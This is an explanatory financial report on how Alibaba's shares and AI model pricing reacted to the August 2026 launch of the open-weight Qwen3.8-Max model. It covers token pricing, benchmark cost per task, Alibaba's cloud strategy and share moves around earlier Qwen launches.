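# Market and pricing reaction to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max launch

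## Alibaba's two share listings and how AI models are priced

On Monday 3 August 2026, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max, an artificial intelligence (AI) model that takes in text, images and video. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong to close at HK$125.2 (about US$16), according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 4)* (2026). In New York, they rose 4.5% before regular trading opened, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). A day after the launch, Bloomberg's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* (2026) reported that a run of Chinese launches had left a "death zone" for any developer with neither frontier technology nor very low prices.

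### What Alibaba sells

Alibaba earns most of its revenue from online shopping. In the quarter to 30 June 2026, the last full quarter before the launch, the group took in RMB269.0 billion (US$39.6 billion), according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Its e-commerce arm, which runs the Taobao and Tmall marketplaces in China, a fast-delivery business and the overseas site AliExpress, brought in RMB205.9 billion, equal to about 77% of the group total. The cloud segment, which combines Alibaba Cloud with the chip designer T-Head, brought in RMB48.4 billion, or 18%. The segment that develops the Qwen models and the applications built on them brought in RMB3.3 billion, just over 1%. Maps, online health, entertainment and other businesses added about 11%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the segments sell to one another and the group total excludes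 those sales.

These figures suggest that a new Qwen model matters little to shareholders, and that Qwen has so far been expensive. The Qwen segment made an adjusted operating loss of RMB13.9 billion in the quarter, while e-commerce earned RMB39.7 billion and the cloud segment earned RMB5.6 billion. A better model is more likely to raise profit through the cloud segment. Alibaba planned to release Qwen3.8-Max through Model Studio, an Alibaba Cloud platform, and AI-related products already made up about a quarter of the cloud segment's revenue. The cloud segment is also growing much faster than the rest of the company. Its revenue reached RMB61.0 billion in the September quarter, about 22% of the group's total, compared with RMB4.4 billion for the Qwen segment, according to *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial daily Securities Times (证券时报).

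Investors had less detail than this on the day of the launch. Alibaba first reported the model labs as a separate segment in its June-quarter results, published on 20 August. Until then, it had included them in "All others", alongside the maps and entertainment businesses.

### Hong Kong shares and New York ADSs

Alibaba has one class of ordinary shares, which trade in Hong Kong under the code 9988. Investors in New York trade American depositary shares (ADSs) under the symbol BABA. A bank issues ADSs in the United States against foreign shares it holds, and each Alibaba ADS represents eight ordinary shares. Holders can exchange one form for the other, so a lasting price gap would give traders a reason to buy the cheaper form and sell the more expensive one.

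Multiplying the Hong Kong price by eight and converting it into US dollars makes the two prices comparable. The conversion adds little uncertainty, because the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's central bank, keeps the exchange rate between 7.75 and 7.85 Hong Kong dollars per US dollar. The 3 August close of HK$125.2 equals HK$1,001.60 per ADS, which is US$129.24 at a rate of 7.75 and US$127.59 at 7.85, a difference of 1.3%. A one-day move of several per cent in either market must therefore come from something other than the currency.

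Trading hours matter more, because news that comes out during the Chinese working day moves the Hong Kong price first. The main session in Hong Kong ends at 4 p.m., and in August the regular session in New York opens at 9:30 p.m. Hong Kong time. RTHK's *Alibaba goes next level with Qwen-3.8-Max launch* (2026) appeared at 1:13 p.m. in Hong Kong (1:13 a.m. in New York), with nearly three hours of Hong Kong trading left.

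Alibaba's Hong Kong and New York prices can differ widely for some hours after such news. On 24 September 2025, when Alibaba unveiled an earlier model, Qwen3-Max, its Hong Kong shares closed at HK$174.00, or US$22.38, according to Yicai's *Alibaba's Stock in Hong Kong Hits Four-Year High*. At that price, the eight shares represented by one ADS were worth about US$179. The latest New York close, from the day before, was US$163.08 per ADS. The New York price was set before the announcement and the Hong Kong price after it, so the gap of nearly 10% did not show that the ADSs were a bargain.

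The rises of 7% and 4.5% in August 2026 are not independent reactions to Qwen3.8-Max, because traders in New York could see how the Hong Kong shares had moved before their own regular session began. The percentages also have different starting points, since each measures the change from that market's previous close. New York's Friday session ends at 4 a.m. on Saturday in Hong Kong, about twelve hours after Hong Kong's session. Whatever moves the ADSs during that session affects the Hong Kong price only on Monday, when its effect is mixed with that of Monday's news.

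### Open-weight and closed models

Qwen3.8-Max is an open-weight model, meaning developers can download its parameters, or weights, and run or adapt the model themselves under its licence. Alibaba released the weights in August. Many people call such models "open source", but Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco firm that tests AI models, prefers "open weights" in its *Benchmarking Methodology* because many of the licences don't meet the full definition of open-source software. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model.

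Whether a model is open-weight or closed affects its price. Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model and compete with its developer to sell access, while the developer of a closed model decides who may offer it and has more control over the price. Hardware is still a barrier. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max's 2.4 trillion parameters fill 2.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Oman Observer's *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026) explained that Alibaba held down the running cost with a "mixture-of-experts" design, which divides the work among specialised parts of the model and uses only 95 billion parameters at a time. This reduces computation, but the machine must still have all the parameters available.

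A model family can also include both open and closed models. Alibaba followed the open August model with a September revision, which Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists as proprietary, so figures for "Qwen3.8 Max" may refer to either model.

The price comparison includes five other developers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, sells the closed GPT models. Anthropic, which Bloomberg presents as OpenAI's main American rival, sells the closed Claude models, including Claude Fable 5, which Alibaba compared with Qwen3.8-Max at the launch. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, set off a worldwide fall in technology shares in early 2025 with its V3 and R1 models, and released the very cheap V4-Flash on 31 July 2026. Moonshot AI, another Chinese startup, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than Alibaba's model. Z.ai, in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 in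 June, and Bloomberg described it as the highest-ranked open-source model in the world at that time.

### Tokens, prices and bills

Software developers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they pay by the token. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. It averages about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same document can yield more tokens for one model than for another. Since providers generally bill in their own model's tokens, list prices per million tokens are not exactly comparable across models.

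The input price applies to what the customer sends, such as instructions, questions and documents. The output price applies to what the model generates and is normally higher. For DeepSeek's V4-Flash, for example, the Oman Observer gave prices of $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Many providers also quote a lower price for cached input, which is text that the customer sends again after the provider has processed it and stored the result. The discount for cached input on the September revision of Qwen3.8-Max was 88%.

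Cached input matters most for agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. At each step, the agent typically sends the model the whole history of the task, most of which is unchanged from the step before. Artificial Analysis combines the three prices into a "blended" figure by assuming seven cached tokens and two fresh input tokens for every output token.

A customer's bill depends on the number of tokens as well as these prices. Reasoning models generate a lot of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and customers generally pay for it as output even if they never read it. In the invented example below, two models do the same task, and caching is left out.

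| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $1 | $2 |
| Output price per million tokens | $4 | $10 |
| Input tokens used | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Output tokens used | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of input | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Cost of output | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Total bill | $2.20 | $1.40 |

Model A has the lower price on both lines, but its bill is 57% larger. At these prices, it would be cheaper only if it finished the task in fewer than 300,000 output tokens, three times the number Model B needs. Token use does differ on this scale in practice. Artificial Analysis found that the September revision of Qwen3.8-Max generated 151 million output tokens on one set of tests, against a median of 65.8 million for comparable models.

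### The Intelligence Index and cost per task

Comparing bills fairly requires a common set of tasks and a measure of how well each model did them. Artificial Analysis supplies both, and much of the argument over prices in August 2026 relies on its figures. Its Intelligence Index is a composite score from several benchmarks, or standard tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which groups nine benchmarks into four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The knowledge-work tests include 91 tasks from simulated business projects, in which a model must search large collections of files and produce finished documents. The coding tests include changes to real open-source software. Part of the general knowledge category rewards a model for declining to guess when it cannot recall a fact.

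The index is a reasonable summary of general ability, but it has limits that particularly affect Chinese models. Its tests are mainly English text, whereas many of Alibaba's customers work in Chinese. AI models also do some of the grading. For the business projects, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges to reduce any bias towards a judge's own model family, but all the judges are models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The firm cautions that the index may not apply to every use.

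Cost per task measures how much a model costs to run on the same tests. Artificial Analysis multiplies the input, cached and output tokens a model used by their respective prices, then calculates an average per task, with each benchmark weighted as in the index. It uses either the developer's own prices or the median across all the companies that host the model. As in the invented example, a model that generates more tokens costs more per task even at identical token prices. Because the figure is an average over benchmark tasks, a customer with short, simple requests may pay far less. The calculation also divides by all tasks, including those the model got wrong, so it leaves out what a customer would spend on repeating or repairing failed work.

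Both measures changed during 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task on 16 June with version 4.1 of the index. At the time, it described this as the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks, and did not mention weights. Claude Fable 5 led that version with a score of 60. The firm's home page dates its evaluation of Qwen3.8-Max to 5 August, two days after the launch, and the release of version 4.1.1 to 6 August. Version 5 replaced version 4.1.1 later in the year, and even the update from 5.0.1 to 5.0.2 introduced a newer edition of one of the coding tests.

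Comparing results from different versions can be badly misleading. On version 5.0.2, the September revision of Qwen3.8-Max scored 34 and cost $10.03 per task. In early August, when version 4.1 was current, Claude Fable 5 cost $3.15 per task. Because the models were tested on different versions, these figures don't show that Alibaba's model has little more than half of Fable 5's ability or costs three times as much to use.

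## Eddie Wu's plan to earn cloud revenue from AI models, 2025 to mid-2026

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, also heads its cloud unit. In February 2025 he told investors that the clearest way to earn money from AI was to rent out computing power for running AI models, whoever had developed them. Over the next 15 months he added plans for data centres, chips and agents. Meanwhile, Alibaba gave away hundreds of Qwen models and kept its strongest ones for paying customers.

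### The AGI goal and the RMB 380 billion plan

On 20 February 2025, Wu told analysts that Alibaba's main aim in AI was artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. He described AGI as AI that can match or replace 80% of human capabilities. He argued that because pay for mental and physical work makes up about half of world economic output, AGI could influence or even replace activity on that scale. That figure indicates the size of the potential market, but not when AGI might arrive or how much of the income would go to Alibaba.

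Alex Yao, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked Wu whether DeepSeek's free models had shifted profit from models to the computing power they run on. Wu answered that models from different developers were becoming more alike, and that both open and closed models would need a cloud to run on. He compared AI to electricity and Alibaba's cloud to the power grid. On this view, Alibaba can earn money from customers who prefer a rival's model, as long as they run it on Alibaba's cloud.

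In prepared remarks published by Alibaba Group (2025), Wu named three areas for more investment over three years: computing infrastructure, AI models and the applications built on them, and AI features for existing businesses. Four days later, Alibaba said it would invest at least RMB 380 billion (US$53 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on AI and cloud in the previous decade (Alibaba Group, *Alibaba to Invest RMB380 billion in AI and Cloud Infrastructure*, 2025). The company did not explain how it would divide the money or which projects it would support (Fortune, 2025).

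Wu had said spending would be roughly even from year to year, which implies about RMB 127 billion a year, or RMB 32 billion a quarter. A Citigroup analyst noted on the February call that Alibaba's capital spending had already almost doubled to RMB 31 billion in the last quarter of 2024. The plan therefore committed Alibaba to spending at about that recent peak for three years.

### Models as the operating system and the cloud as the computer

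Wu gave a broader justification for the plan at Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, the day Alibaba's Hong Kong shares jumped to a four-year high. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he predicted that large models would become the next operating system. People would describe what they wanted in ordinary language, and a model would find or write the software to do it. He also predicted that the "super AI cloud", with millions of processors in data centres running those models, would become the next computer. He expected only five or six such clouds to exist worldwide.

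He also said that Qwen would be the "Android" of the AI era. Google lets phone makers use Android for free and earns money from services and advertising on those phones. In Alibaba's case, the money would come from its cloud. The comparison is imperfect because most Android phones sold outside China come with Google's services installed, while a downloaded Qwen model isn't tied to Alibaba Cloud.

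Wu also expected models to run on all kinds of devices, which could limit cloud revenue because Alibaba Cloud cannot bill for tasks that a phone or laptop completes by itself. He called the current practice of reaching models through an API a primitive stage. In February he had predicted that clouds would generate 95% of all tokens. Both predictions could be true if devices handle only small jobs.

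Wu said more investment would follow the RMB 380 billion. He expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

### Chips, agents and a rebuilt cloud in 2026

In March 2026, Alibaba formed Alibaba Token Hub, a business group led by Wu, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba’s Cloud Revenue Growth Accelerates to 40% as AI Strategy Delivers* (2026). The group was created to focus on "model as a service", the industry's term for selling access to models and charging by use.

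At a summit in Hangzhou in May, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, introduced the Zhenwu M890, an AI processor with 144 gigabytes of memory and three times the performance of its predecessor, according to Alibaba Cloud. A new server, the Panjiu AL128, combines 128 AI processors. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 terabytes of weights, which would need 17 M890s to hold, and the model needs more memory to answer requests. One AL128 fitted with M890s could hold such a model several times over.

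Alibaba designed the server for agents, which send frequent, unpredictable bursts of requests. It also launched Qwen3.7-Max, a model for long tasks. In an internal test, the model worked for 35 hours without human help, called on other software more than 1,000 times and wrote code for the M890 that ran ten times as fast as the manufacturer's own version. Wu cares about agents because a task like this uses the cloud for many hours, while a single chatbot question uses it for a few seconds.

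### How a free model can bring in cloud revenue

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, argued for free models in Dubai in 2026, according to Alibaba Group's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*. He said that companies that only develop models find it hard to earn money from open ones, but a company that also sells cloud computing can earn money from that service. For this to work, developers have to adopt the model, enough of them have to rent it from Alibaba, their use has to grow faster than prices fall, and Alibaba has to serve them at a low enough cost.

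Adoption is the best documented part of the plan. According to Alibaba Cloud, by September 2025 users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models and its Wan video and image models more than 600 million times, and had built about 170,000 models derived from them. A developer who has adapted Qwen and tested a product on it has a reason to keep using Qwen models. But downloads bring in no money, and one developer may account for many of them. Developers may also have little loyalty to Qwen, since Wu said that models were becoming more alike.

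Some of these developers become cloud customers because large models need expensive hardware, and many would rather pay by the token than buy servers. More than a million companies and individuals were using Qwen through Model Studio by September 2025, and the platform's customer base grew eightfold in the year to March 2026.

Rival hosts could take some of this cloud revenue by charging less than Alibaba for the same open model, because they have no development costs to recover. How freely they can do so depends on the licence. Wu's remark that every model needs a cloud also applies to competitors' clouds. Alibaba has some protection because Model Studio also sells other developers' models, so it can compete with those developers in the same way. Wu described China's AI startups as partners in this business on the May 2026 earnings call, according to a transcript published by VectorShift.

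He also said on that call that most of the platform's revenue came from Alibaba's own models. He did not say how much of that revenue came from open models and how much from closed ones, and Alibaba has not published how many customers began with a free download. The claim that free models lead to cloud sales is plausible, but these figures cannot confirm it because they would look much the same if customers had come mainly for the closed models.

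Agents then increase how much each customer uses. Wu said in September 2025 that token consumption was doubling every two to three months, a pace that would multiply it by 16 to 64 in a year. In May 2026 he said use of Model Studio had grown more than tenfold since November or December, largely because models had become better at writing code. Agents also need ordinary processors and storage, so they can raise sales of Alibaba's older cloud products.

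Rising token use increases revenue only if prices don't fall too far. If token use tripled in a year while a price war cut prices by 75%, the provider would process three times the volume for a quarter less revenue. DeepSeek's cheap models make this a real danger in China. In February 2025 Wu conceded that fierce domestic competition would make cloud margins there different from those abroad. By May 2026, however, he was reporting that Alibaba had raised its token prices, that customers had accepted the increases, and that some were still waiting for access because the company could not meet demand. Those conditions help any seller, and they may not last once competitors have built more capacity.

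The last part of the plan is to lower the cost of serving each token. Wu said leading AI chip vendors earn gross margins of 60% to 80%. Alibaba can avoid paying that margin by designing its own chips. T-Head had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips by May 2026. Over 100,000 were running in Alibaba's public cloud, according to the company's summary of its March-quarter results.

Wu acknowledged that Chinese chips lag behind the best foreign ones in energy and production efficiency. Electricity and extra hardware therefore use up part of what Alibaba saves on the purchase price. He also said that T-Head's share of Alibaba's infrastructure was still "relatively low" because Chinese factories could not make enough chips. A new server cost twice as much as the same machine a year earlier, which Wu argued gave Alibaba pricing power because it already owned a large stock of servers. The higher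 price also means that the rest of the RMB 380 billion will buy less computing than Alibaba could have expected in early 2025.

### Why opening a Max model was a change

Alibaba had usually given away its smaller models and sold access to the largest. According to Fortune (2025), it said that all of the first Qwen3 models, launched in April 2025, were open source. It treated its "Max" models differently. *Alibaba’s Core Businesses Reignite Growth as AI Strategy Delivers Strong Results*, published on the company's news site, Alizila, described Qwen2.5-Max as proprietary. When Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max on the day of Wu's September speech, it offered the model through its API and chat site but did not release the weights, although Geopolitechs introduced it as open source.

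This division suited the cloud business because free models attracted developers, and those who needed the best model had to pay Alibaba for it. The company seemed to move further in that direction in 2026, when the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reported a strategic shift towards models that Alibaba could make money from. Disagreements over strategy had led senior members of the Qwen team to leave, and Zhou Jingren, formerly Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, had taken charge.

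Alibaba therefore went against both the earlier practice and the reported shift when it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August. After the release, it was no longer the only source of its best model. One plausible motive is that strong open models from other Chinese developers, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had made a closed model harder to sell.

The model is so large that most customers still have to rent it from a cloud company, which limited what Alibaba gave up by opening it. But those customers can go to Alibaba's competitors, because other large cloud companies also have the hardware to run it. Within weeks, Alibaba returned to its older practice and kept the September revision closed.

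### The targets of May 2026

On 13 May 2026, Wu told investors that he expected annual recurring revenue (ARR) from model and application services to pass RMB 10 billion in the June quarter and RMB 30 billion by the end of the year, according to Alibaba Cloud. ARR is current subscription or usage revenue scaled up to a full year. An ARR of RMB 30 billion in December would mean revenue of about RMB 2.5 billion a month by then, and considerably less than RMB 30 billion for 2026 as a whole. The measure covers payments for models through Model Studio, including other developers' models, and subscriptions to Alibaba's AI software.

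The ARR had already passed RMB 8 billion when Wu spoke, which made the June target fairly safe. Reaching RMB 30 billion by December required growth of about 19% a month, which is steep but much slower than the recent pace. DIGITIMES reported that the ARR had grown more than tenfold since late 2025, which works out to at least 45% a month. The transcript doesn't make clear whether Wu's "10x" referred to revenue or usage. If he meant usage, revenue may have grown more slowly, and the year-end target would be harder to reach.

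Wu also expected AI products to overtake conventional computing as the cloud unit's largest source of revenue, rising from 30% of sales to outside customers in the March quarter to more than 50% in about a year. Outside sales were growing by 40% a year. At that rate, every RMB 100 of sales would become RMB 140, and AI products would have to grow from RMB 30 to RMB 70 to reach half. That is a rise of 133%, in keeping with the triple-digit growth Alibaba had reported for 11 quarters in a row. But conventional products would not grow from their current RMB 70, so the AI share alone is a poor measure of the unit's health. Wu predicted that total growth would exceed 40%, which would leave room for both parts to expand.

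Alibaba also has a more demanding, longer-term goal of earning more than US$100 billion a year in cloud and AI revenue from outside customers within five years. The March-quarter figures imply outside cloud sales of about RMB 30 billion for the quarter, or roughly US$17 billion a year. Reaching the goal would require growth of about 42% a year, slightly faster than the cloud unit grew in its best recent quarter.

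### Cloud growth, negative cash flow and the sceptics

Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* contains the latest accounts before the Qwen3.8-Max launch, covering the quarter and fiscal year to 31 March 2026. Free cash flow, the last line in the table, is roughly the cash a business generates minus its spending on buildings and equipment.

| RMB billion | March quarter 2025 | March quarter 2026 | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
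|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 30.1 | 41.6 | 118.0 | 158.1 |
| Cloud adjusted operating profit | 2.4 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 14.3 |
| Group cash from operations | 27.5 | 9.4 | 163.5 | 76.2 |
| Group free cash flow | 3.7 | −17.3 | 73.9 | −46.6 |

Cloud growth rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2024 to 34% in the September quarter of 2025 and 36% in the quarter after that, according to Alibaba Group (2026), before reaching 38% in the March quarter of 2026. The cloud unit's adjusted operating profit stayed at about 9% of its revenue in both fiscal years. That margin overstates the AI business's profitability because it excludes the model labs, which were still part of "All others", where the adjusted loss grew from RMB 9.5 billion to RMB 35.7 billion in a year.

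Capital spending in the March quarter was RMB 26.9 billion, almost three times the group's operating cash flow but below the RMB 32 billion a quarter that the three-year plan implies. Wu still expected spending to eventually exceed the plan's RMB 380 billion. He added that Alibaba was acquiring a good deal of extra computing capacity as an operating expense, which capital spending excludes.

Doubts about the plan began when it was announced. Chen reported in *Alibaba Sinks After CEO Says Chinese Firm Will Invest USD52 Billion* that Alibaba's Hong Kong shares were down 2.8% at HK$131.90 in early afternoon trading the day after the announcement. They had risen about 14% on strong results the previous Friday, so some investors may have been taking profits. Caixin Global (2025) warned that the investment would reduce short-term profit at a cloud business that already earned less than its American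 rivals. In May 2026, KrASIA observed that the shares of Alibaba and Tencent, another Chinese internet company, had performed weakly despite heavy spending on AI. Even after rising 7% on 3 August, Alibaba's shares closed about 5% below their February 2025 price of HK$131.90.

On the May call, UBS analyst Kenneth Fong said AI investment had produced 40% cloud growth but had weighed heavily on cash flow and profit, and he asked how investors should judge the return. Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, replied that Taobao and Tmall produced stable cash, that losses in fast delivery would narrow substantially within two years, and that Alibaba held about US$38 billion more in cash than it owed. That balance was healthy but had fallen from almost US$52 billion at the end of 2024.

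Wu compared the spending to building two factories, one to train models and one to run them. He said that no AI processor on Alibaba's servers was idle and that the return over three to five years was "extremely clear". Full use shows that the data centres are needed, but not that they will earn a good return, which also depends on the price customers pay and how long the hardware stays competitive. The M890's threefold improvement on its predecessor suggests that AI chips can become outdated quickly, although server prices have doubled, which makes existing machines more valuable for now.

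Xu attributed the negative cash flow mainly to AI, but judging by the accounts, investment in fast delivery was another large cause. Adjusted operating profit at Alibaba's Chinese e-commerce business fell by RMB 86 billion in the fiscal year, and the company listed this investment first among the reasons. Cash flow could therefore improve a great deal if competition in food and grocery delivery eased, even if AI earned no more.

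Cloud margins would be better evidence of the return on the AI investment. Wu predicted significantly higher gross margins over two to three years, with the first improvement in one or two quarters. He also told analysts that margin was "still secondary" to growth and market share. If a price war came, those priorities would favour cutting prices to keep customers, which would lower the return that Fong had asked about.

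## How the shares moved on earlier Qwen launches and on the July 2026 preview

Alibaba's shares rose on earlier Qwen launch days, but they moved as much on many days without a launch. Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July 2026, so by 3 August investors had already had two weeks to react to it.

### Launch days from September 2025 to July 2026

The table gives two figures for each launch because news reports often quote a mid-session price that differs from the closing price. Each percentage is the change from the previous day's close in Hong Kong.

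| Trading day | Model | Intraday high | Close | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max preview | HK$138.0 (+4.7%) | HK$137.3 (+4.2%) | Reports that Alibaba was developing an AI chip |
| 24 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | HK$174.9 (+9.7%) | HK$174.0 (+9.2%) | Eddie Wu's pledge of further AI spending |
| 20 July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max preview | HK$118.9 by 1:10 p.m. (+5.6%) | About HK$116.8 (+3.7%) | Rebound across the Hong Kong market |

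The 2025 prices come from TipRanks' *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd. (9988) Historical Prices*. Kaohoon International's *Alibaba Surges 4% following Latest AI Breakthrough, Announcing ‘Qwen3-Max-Preview’* put the first rise at "as much as 4%" with the shares at HK$138.00, but by TipRanks' prices that was 4.7% above the previous close of HK$131.80.

The shares rose on 24 September but had lost half of that gain two trading days later. On 17 October they closed at HK$154.40, below their level before the launch.

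A rise of about 4% was also fairly ordinary for Alibaba. Daily prices from TipRanks and Stock Alarm, another site for investors, cover 108 trading days from 7 August 2025 to 13 January 2026. The shares rose by at least 4% on 13 of those days, or about once every eight trading days, and fell by at least 4% on seven.

Rises of 7% or more were much rarer. The shares had two in the same period, the 9.2% rise on 24 September and an 18.5% rise on 1 September. The 1 September rise followed quarterly results in which cloud revenue grew faster than analysts expected.

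### Why these launches are a biased sample

Journalists are more likely to write about a launch and the share price together when the price has moved. Launches that left the shares flat tend to be missing from that coverage, so averaging the reported moves would overstate the usual effect.

Alibaba also releases models so often that a reporter looking for the cause of a rise will usually find a recent launch. Yicai reported in September 2025 that the company had released more than 300 open models since 2023. That is about one every three days, although many came out in batches. Alibaba tends to hold its biggest launches at conferences where it has other news to announce, so nobody can separate the effect of Qwen3-Max on 24 September from that of Wu's speech and spending pledge.

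Alibaba also launched Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026 and Qwen3.7-Plus, which handles images as well as text, in June. The table leaves them out because their launch-day moves are harder to establish, but a fuller list might look quite different. The shares fell by a quarter over roughly that period, from HK$127.8 in early afternoon trading on 21 May (etnet, 2026) to about HK$95.8 on 7 July. The new models didn't prevent the fall, though they may have slowed it.

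Three launches are too few for a fairer test, which would use a complete list of releases, compiled without looking at share prices, and compare each day's move with the wider market's.

### July 2026 before the preview

The next table makes that comparison for five days in July, using the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong. The last column subtracts the index's move from Alibaba's to give a rough abnormal return, the part of a share's move that the wider market's move does not explain. This assumes that Alibaba normally moves one for one with the index. The differences are slightly too small because Alibaba is itself part of the index.

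| Trading day | Main news | Alibaba | Hang Seng Tech | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Forecasts of Alibaba's results | +12.2% | About +5% | About +7 |
| 16 July | Qwen's role in Apple's AI service in China | +3.1% | +2.0% | +1.1 |
| 17 July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | −3.7% | −4.4% | +0.7 |
| 20 July | Qwen3.8-Max preview | +3.7% | +2.8% | +0.9 |
| 22 July | Worries about Tencent's games revenue | Nearly −3% | −3.0% | About 0 |

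Alibaba's shares had their best day of the month on 8 July, for reasons unrelated to a model launch. *Why Alibaba shares just scored their strongest gains in Hong Kong* (Feng, 2026) attributed the rise to analysts' forecasts for the June quarter. UBS and Jefferies both expected revenue growth of 9%, up from 3% the previous quarter, and UBS expected the cloud unit to grow by 45%. Feng writes for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, but the forecasts came from the banks.

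Hong Kong technology shares were generally strong that day. Qin (2026), in *Hong Kong Stocks Rebound as Investors Rebalance Portfolios*, noted that a report of DeepSeek's interest in making its own chip had also improved the mood. Alibaba still beat the index by about seven points, several times its margin on the day of the preview.

The Apple news came a week later, on 15 July, when China's internet regulator published registrations for seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's, according to the online broker Webull. Alibaba confirmed that Qwen would supply text and image features for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI functions, on devices in China. Alibaba's shares led the market the next day, according to RTHK's *Hang Seng Index ends up amid tech hit for mainland* (2026). Some later articles mentioned this news together with the preview, including *阿里巴巴股價因發布Qwen3.8 Max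 AI模型而大漲* (2026) from the Taiwanese business news service 台灣產經新聞網. Investors had responded to the Apple deal three days before the preview came out.

### Kimi K3 and the sell-off of 17 July

On Friday 17 July Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which the company called the largest open-weight model yet released. Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz that it ranked below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but beat the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on coding and agent tests. K3 also cost much less than Fable 5.

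Moonshot's direct competitors lost the most. Z.ai, which trades in Hong Kong under its Chinese name, Zhipu, closed down 28.5%, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 15.6%, according to *港股收评* (2026), a closing report from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Both companies depend on their models for most of their business. Alibaba, which doesn't and had also invested in Moonshot, fell slightly less than the index.

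The selling spread well beyond China. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7%, even though its quarterly operating profit had risen 77%, and that shares in SoftBank, a Japanese group investors often use as a proxy for OpenAI, fell 9%. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, lost 1.4%, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Steve Hou, head of research at the data firm Silicon Data, told MarketWatch that capable open models would put pressure on the prices of the leading American developers. Investors also had reason to question whether those developers needed to spend so much on chips if a Chinese startup could nearly match them with less computing power.

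Chip shares had started falling earlier, so Kimi K3 did not cause all of this. On 16 July, shares in the South Korean memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung fell by more than 11% and nearly 9%, and the country's main share index dropped 6.4% after its regulator announced measures against market volatility.

### The preview of Qwen3.8-Max and the rise of 20 July

Alibaba released its preview on a Sunday, when the Hong Kong market was closed, two days after Kimi K3's release. Alibaba said the model had 2.4 trillion parameters and was possibly the most powerful after Fable 5, and promised to release the full weights soon, according to *国产大模型密集上新 阿里港股一度涨超5%* (2026), from the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网. Developers could try the preview through Alibaba's cloud platform at about a tenth of the normal price, and the public could use it in the Qwen Chat app.

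On Monday 20 July, the shares rose as much as 5.6%, to HK$118.9, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) report *異動股丨阿里升半成 推旗艦模型Qwen3.8 Max預覽版*. This intraday gain is the source of the "about 5%" in many accounts of the preview. The gain had shrunk to 3.7% by the close, according to 金融界's *港股收评* (2026).

Most of that gain was probably a market rebound. Tencent, which had no part in the launch, rose 3.5%. The preview may have helped other technology shares, in which case subtracting the index would hide some of its effect. McCabe (2026) observed in *Alibaba s'invite parmi les pionniers de l'IA avec son modèle Qwen3.8 Max*, a Dow Jones report in French translation, that markets had generally welcomed the news and that American chip shares had regained ground. But the rebound also included companies with little connection to AI models, such as China Construction Bank, which gained 4.3%,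 according to the state news agency Xinhua's *港股20日涨2.36% 收报25143.05点* (新华网, 2026).

Alibaba's smaller competitors fell again. Z.ai lost more than 19% and MiniMax more than 10%, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指涨2.36% 阿里巴巴、腾讯、美团均涨超3%* (2026). That fits the view of Citi analyst Alicia Yap, whom McCabe quoted, that long-term success would take huge resources and loyal paying customers, which favoured companies like Alibaba that have their own chips, cloud, models and applications. But Z.ai's share price is a poor guide to such judgements, since it jumped 36% the following day, according to a headline in The Standard's *HSI closes below 25000 points weighed by Tencents 7pc decline* (2026).

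### The one-month gain of 30%

Raghunath (2026), in *Alibaba Stock Gains After Unveiling Powerful New AI Model*, put Alibaba's one-month gain at 30%, with the ADSs at US$127 on 3 August. The article appeared on the blog of TIKR, which sells software to investors, but the figure is about right. Dow Jones Newswires' *Alibaba Up Over 10%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026) gave a price of US$108.56 during trading on 8 July, up 13.11% since the start of the month. That implies a price of about US$96 at the end of June, and US$127 is 32% above that.

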